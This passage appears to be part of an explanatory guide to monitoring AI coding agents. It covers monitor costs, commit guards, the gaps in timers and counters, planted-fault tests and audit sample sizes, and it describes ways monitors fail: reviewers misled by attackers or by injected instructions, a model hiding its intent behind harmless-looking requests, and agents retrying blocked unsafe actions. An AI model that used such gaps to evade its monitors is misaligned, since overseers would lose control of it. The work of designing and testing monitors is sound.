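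Codex used credits faster than usual partly because automatic review and sub-agents sometimes ran more often than necessary, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI explained why Codex was burning credits faster than usual*, which draws on a Business Insider report. They could start twice or retry too aggressively after an error. According to 虎嗅网, the usage display made this harder to discover because it listed the automatic reviewer's activity as use of GPT-5.4 and counted requests that had never finished.

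OpenAI reset everyone's limits, undid the changes and added more detailed monitoring of background use. 新浪网's *因用量消耗过快，OpenAI Codex将重置额度* (2026) reports that in August the team found three more problems that affected usage, one of them in long sessions with images.

The share of the lost allowance that went to review is unclear because none of these accounts gives it. In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer with 12,092 turns in a month reports that the reviewer used far more of them than the models the team had chosen. But a review turn may use much less computing than a coding turn, so although review added to the usage, it is unclear whether it was the main cause.

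Even a monitor without bugs can be expensive. The earlier example run of 100 turns adds 2,000 tokens per turn and costs $3.57 with caching. A monitor that rereads the whole trace every five turns makes 20 checks and reads 2.1 million tokens. At the same prices, that costs $1.17 if the monitor's own reads are cached and $6.30 if they are not. Without caching for the monitor, the team pays more for it than for the agent, as Liang and colleagues did with one of their judges.

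A review can also cause extra work for the agent or developer under review. *POSTMORTUM*, a personal account by abstractryan, describes about thirty rounds of review and repair over two weeks, on code the product would not use for some time. Each round fixed a real fault, so every step seemed worthwhile. The rounds stopped when someone decided this part of the code didn't have to pass the review yet. A limit on rounds would have forced that decision much earlier.

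### How often a guard's blocks are warranted

A monitor can look safe just because it blocks many actions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the blocks made by *commit guards* were necessary. These guards check an agent's action when it is about to take effect, because the data may have changed since the agent read it.

For example, an agent reads in a record that a saved copy of some data has passed validation, and decides to put the copy into use. Before it does so, another program changes the record. The agent's action is still safe if the change is a new audit note, but not if the validation has since failed. Both changes raise the record's version number.

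The researchers compared three guards on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless changes. All three stopped every harmful action in the main test. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Guard | Blocks the action if | Harmless changes it blocked | Share of blocks that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global guard | Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 50% |
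| Version guard | The record has changed | 80% | 56% |
| Condition guard | A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 100% |

The first two shares would be much lower in ordinary use, where most changes are harmless. If one change in 100 were harmful and the harmless ones had the same mix as in the test, only about 1% of the version guard's blocks would be needed.

The condition guard's perfect score depends on its list of conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers missing from the list, such as deleting a file that another job had just started to use, and the guard let all five through. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five because those changes raised the record's version number, so precise and crude guards can complement each other.

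Even with the missing condition added, the guard still allowed the file deletion in all 100 trials in which the other job was registering its use of the file at the same moment. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to take turns accessing the record. The same race lets several agents overspend a shared budget.

A guard can fail when it relies on information from the agent. One version guard relied on the version number that the agent wrote in its request, and it allowed unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions. These errors mostly came from two small models that often wrote a wrong number, which sometimes happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the version itself, the guard allowed no unsafe changes. The agents' stated confidence predicted unsafe actions about as well as a coin flip.

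### The regress argument

If every monitor can fail, it may seem that monitoring can never be finished. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't check everything that unattended agents do, so the agents need a monitor.
2. Any monitor can fail, sometimes without a visible sign.
3. Anything that safety depends on, and that can fail without a visible sign, needs a monitor.
4. So the monitor needs a monitor, which needs another, and so on without end.

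The first premise is true of most teams that run many agents. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the amount of code soon exceeds what people can check thoroughly. A team could run fewer agents, but it would give up much of the benefit. The Codex and Tunguz cases support the second premise.

The third claim is too strong, because another monitor is worth having only if it prevents more loss than it costs. If each layer independently misses 10% of faults, a second layer cuts the misses from 10 in 100 to 1, and a third cuts them to 0.1. At some point it makes more sense to accept the remaining risk. These figures don't hold when monitors share errors, since ten copies of the same model may miss what one copy misses. The argument is therefore right that stacking similar monitors won't bring certainty, but that doesn't mean the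 stack has to be endless.

A common reply is that the outermost layer can be very simple, such as a timer or a spending cap. In Codex, for example, a model reviews the agent's actions, and a counter interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. A programmer can test such a counter in every situation that matters, which nobody can do with a language model.

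But the counter reacts only to denials. If the reviewer denies every sixth request, there are never more than nine denials in 50 reviews, and the agent can go on indefinitely. If the reviewer approves everything by mistake, the count stays at zero. Timers and caps have similar gaps:

| Fault | Timer | Spending cap | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a useless action | Ends the run | Ends the run | No-progress rule |
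| Command hangs | Ends the run | No effect | Limit on each command |
| Meter records too little use | Ends the run | Acts too late | Comparison with the bill |
| Agent deletes files within seconds | Too slow | No effect | Check before the action |
| Sandbox has internet access | No effect on the opening | No effect | Connection test |
| Code lets customers read others' invoices | No effect | No effect | Security test |
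| Reviewer approves everything | No effect | No effect | Planted dangerous request |

In a recent example of the third row, OpenAI told Codex users in November 2026 that it had been undercounting the usage from some requests to two of its models (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*). The mistake favoured users, but a limit based on the meter allowed more use than intended.

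The simple layer does limit time and, with an accurate meter, money. It can also handle a monitor crash. The platform can give each agent permission to work for ten minutes at a time, which only a working monitor can renew. If the monitor crashes, the agents stop and somebody finds out, but one crash halts 200 healthy runs.

However, a monitor that works badly would keep renewing the permission. A timer can't detect that, so a team has to measure how many faults the monitor misses.

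### Planted faults and replayed traces

A team can measure recall by planting faults and counting how many the monitor catches. In the 200-agent migration, the team could give one extra sandbox a connection to a harmless test server, fill the disk of another, and put a fake access key in a third.

A monitor with recall *R* (the fraction of faults it catches) will catch all of *n* planted faults with probability *R*ⁿ. If it does catch them all, a team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any recall for which *R*ⁿ is below 0.05. For example, a monitor that catches 59 out of 59 planted faults probably has a recall above 95% for faults of that kind.

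Trębacz and colleagues tested the Codex reviewer on artificial cases. It denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In another test, outside text contained instructions meant to misuse the agent, and the reviewer denied 99.3% of the resulting actions in the main categories. The rate fell to 90.2% when they included deletions and data tampering. They explain that most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to deny, so the rate partly depends on who decides what counts as a fault.

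False alarms were measured on real requests that users had approved, and the reviewer allowed 99.1% of those requests. The other 0.9% were false alarms only if the users were right to approve them, but in Anthropic's experiment most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

Planted faults can't reveal dangers that nobody thought of. The condition guard caught every fault on its list and missed all five that weren't on it, so somebody who didn't build the monitor should design some of the planted faults. Trębacz and colleagues add that people and models who attacked their reviewer found ways to mislead it, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request.

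Replaying saved actions helps to compare monitors. Zheng and colleagues saved 3,456 actions proposed by three models and gave the same ones to every guard, so any difference in results came from the guards. They discovered the problem with version numbers from the agent this way.

A saved action can't show how the agent would respond to being stopped, so the researchers asked the models separately what they would do next. When the stop message mentioned only that the version had changed, and the models saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, they retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. When the message included the failed condition and its current value, they retried it in 1.6%. These were small models, and larger ones may need less explanation. A team also has to record new traces after changing the model, because the saved ones come from the old agent.

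### Auditing the runs nobody flagged

The most direct way to look for missed faults is to have someone closely examine a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag. If the reviewer finds no faults, the sample must still be large enough to support a conclusion.

If a share *p* of the unflagged runs is faulty, a random sample of *n* runs contains no faulty one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a share of *p* or more with 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05, which gives

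*n* ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

In the example at the start, the monitor caught 90 faulty runs and left 98,911 runs unflagged. The table shows what a clean audit would establish.

| Clean runs audited | Faulty share is below | Faults the monitor could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 989 | 8% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99 | 48% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

When faults are this rare, an audit of 299 runs hardly limits the miss rate. At ten minutes per run, the audit in the second row takes about 500 hours and still can't show that the monitor catches half the faults. The last row slightly overstates the work. About 25,600 runs would be enough, because the sample is a large part of all the unflagged runs. A monitor with exactly 90% recall would probably fail that audit, since a sample of that size would contain two or three of its ten misses.

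If the audit finds one faulty run, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. With one faulty run among 299, the true share of faulty runs could therefore be as high as 1.6%.

All of this assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 clean runs to reach the 1% bound. If the auditor is a language model that makes the same errors as the monitor, even a very large audit may find none of the faults.

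A team can learn more from the same amount of review by checking a larger share of the runs in risky groups. If 300 of the unflagged runs handled access keys, an auditor could read all 300 and count the misses in that group, exactly except for the auditor's own mistakes. The team would still need a separate random sample to cover the remaining runs.

The team with 200 agents could audit five unflagged runs after each night's work and reach 299 in 60 nights. The result would apply only if the agents, their tasks and the monitor stayed much the same, so the team would have to restart the count if it introduced a new model in the sixth week.
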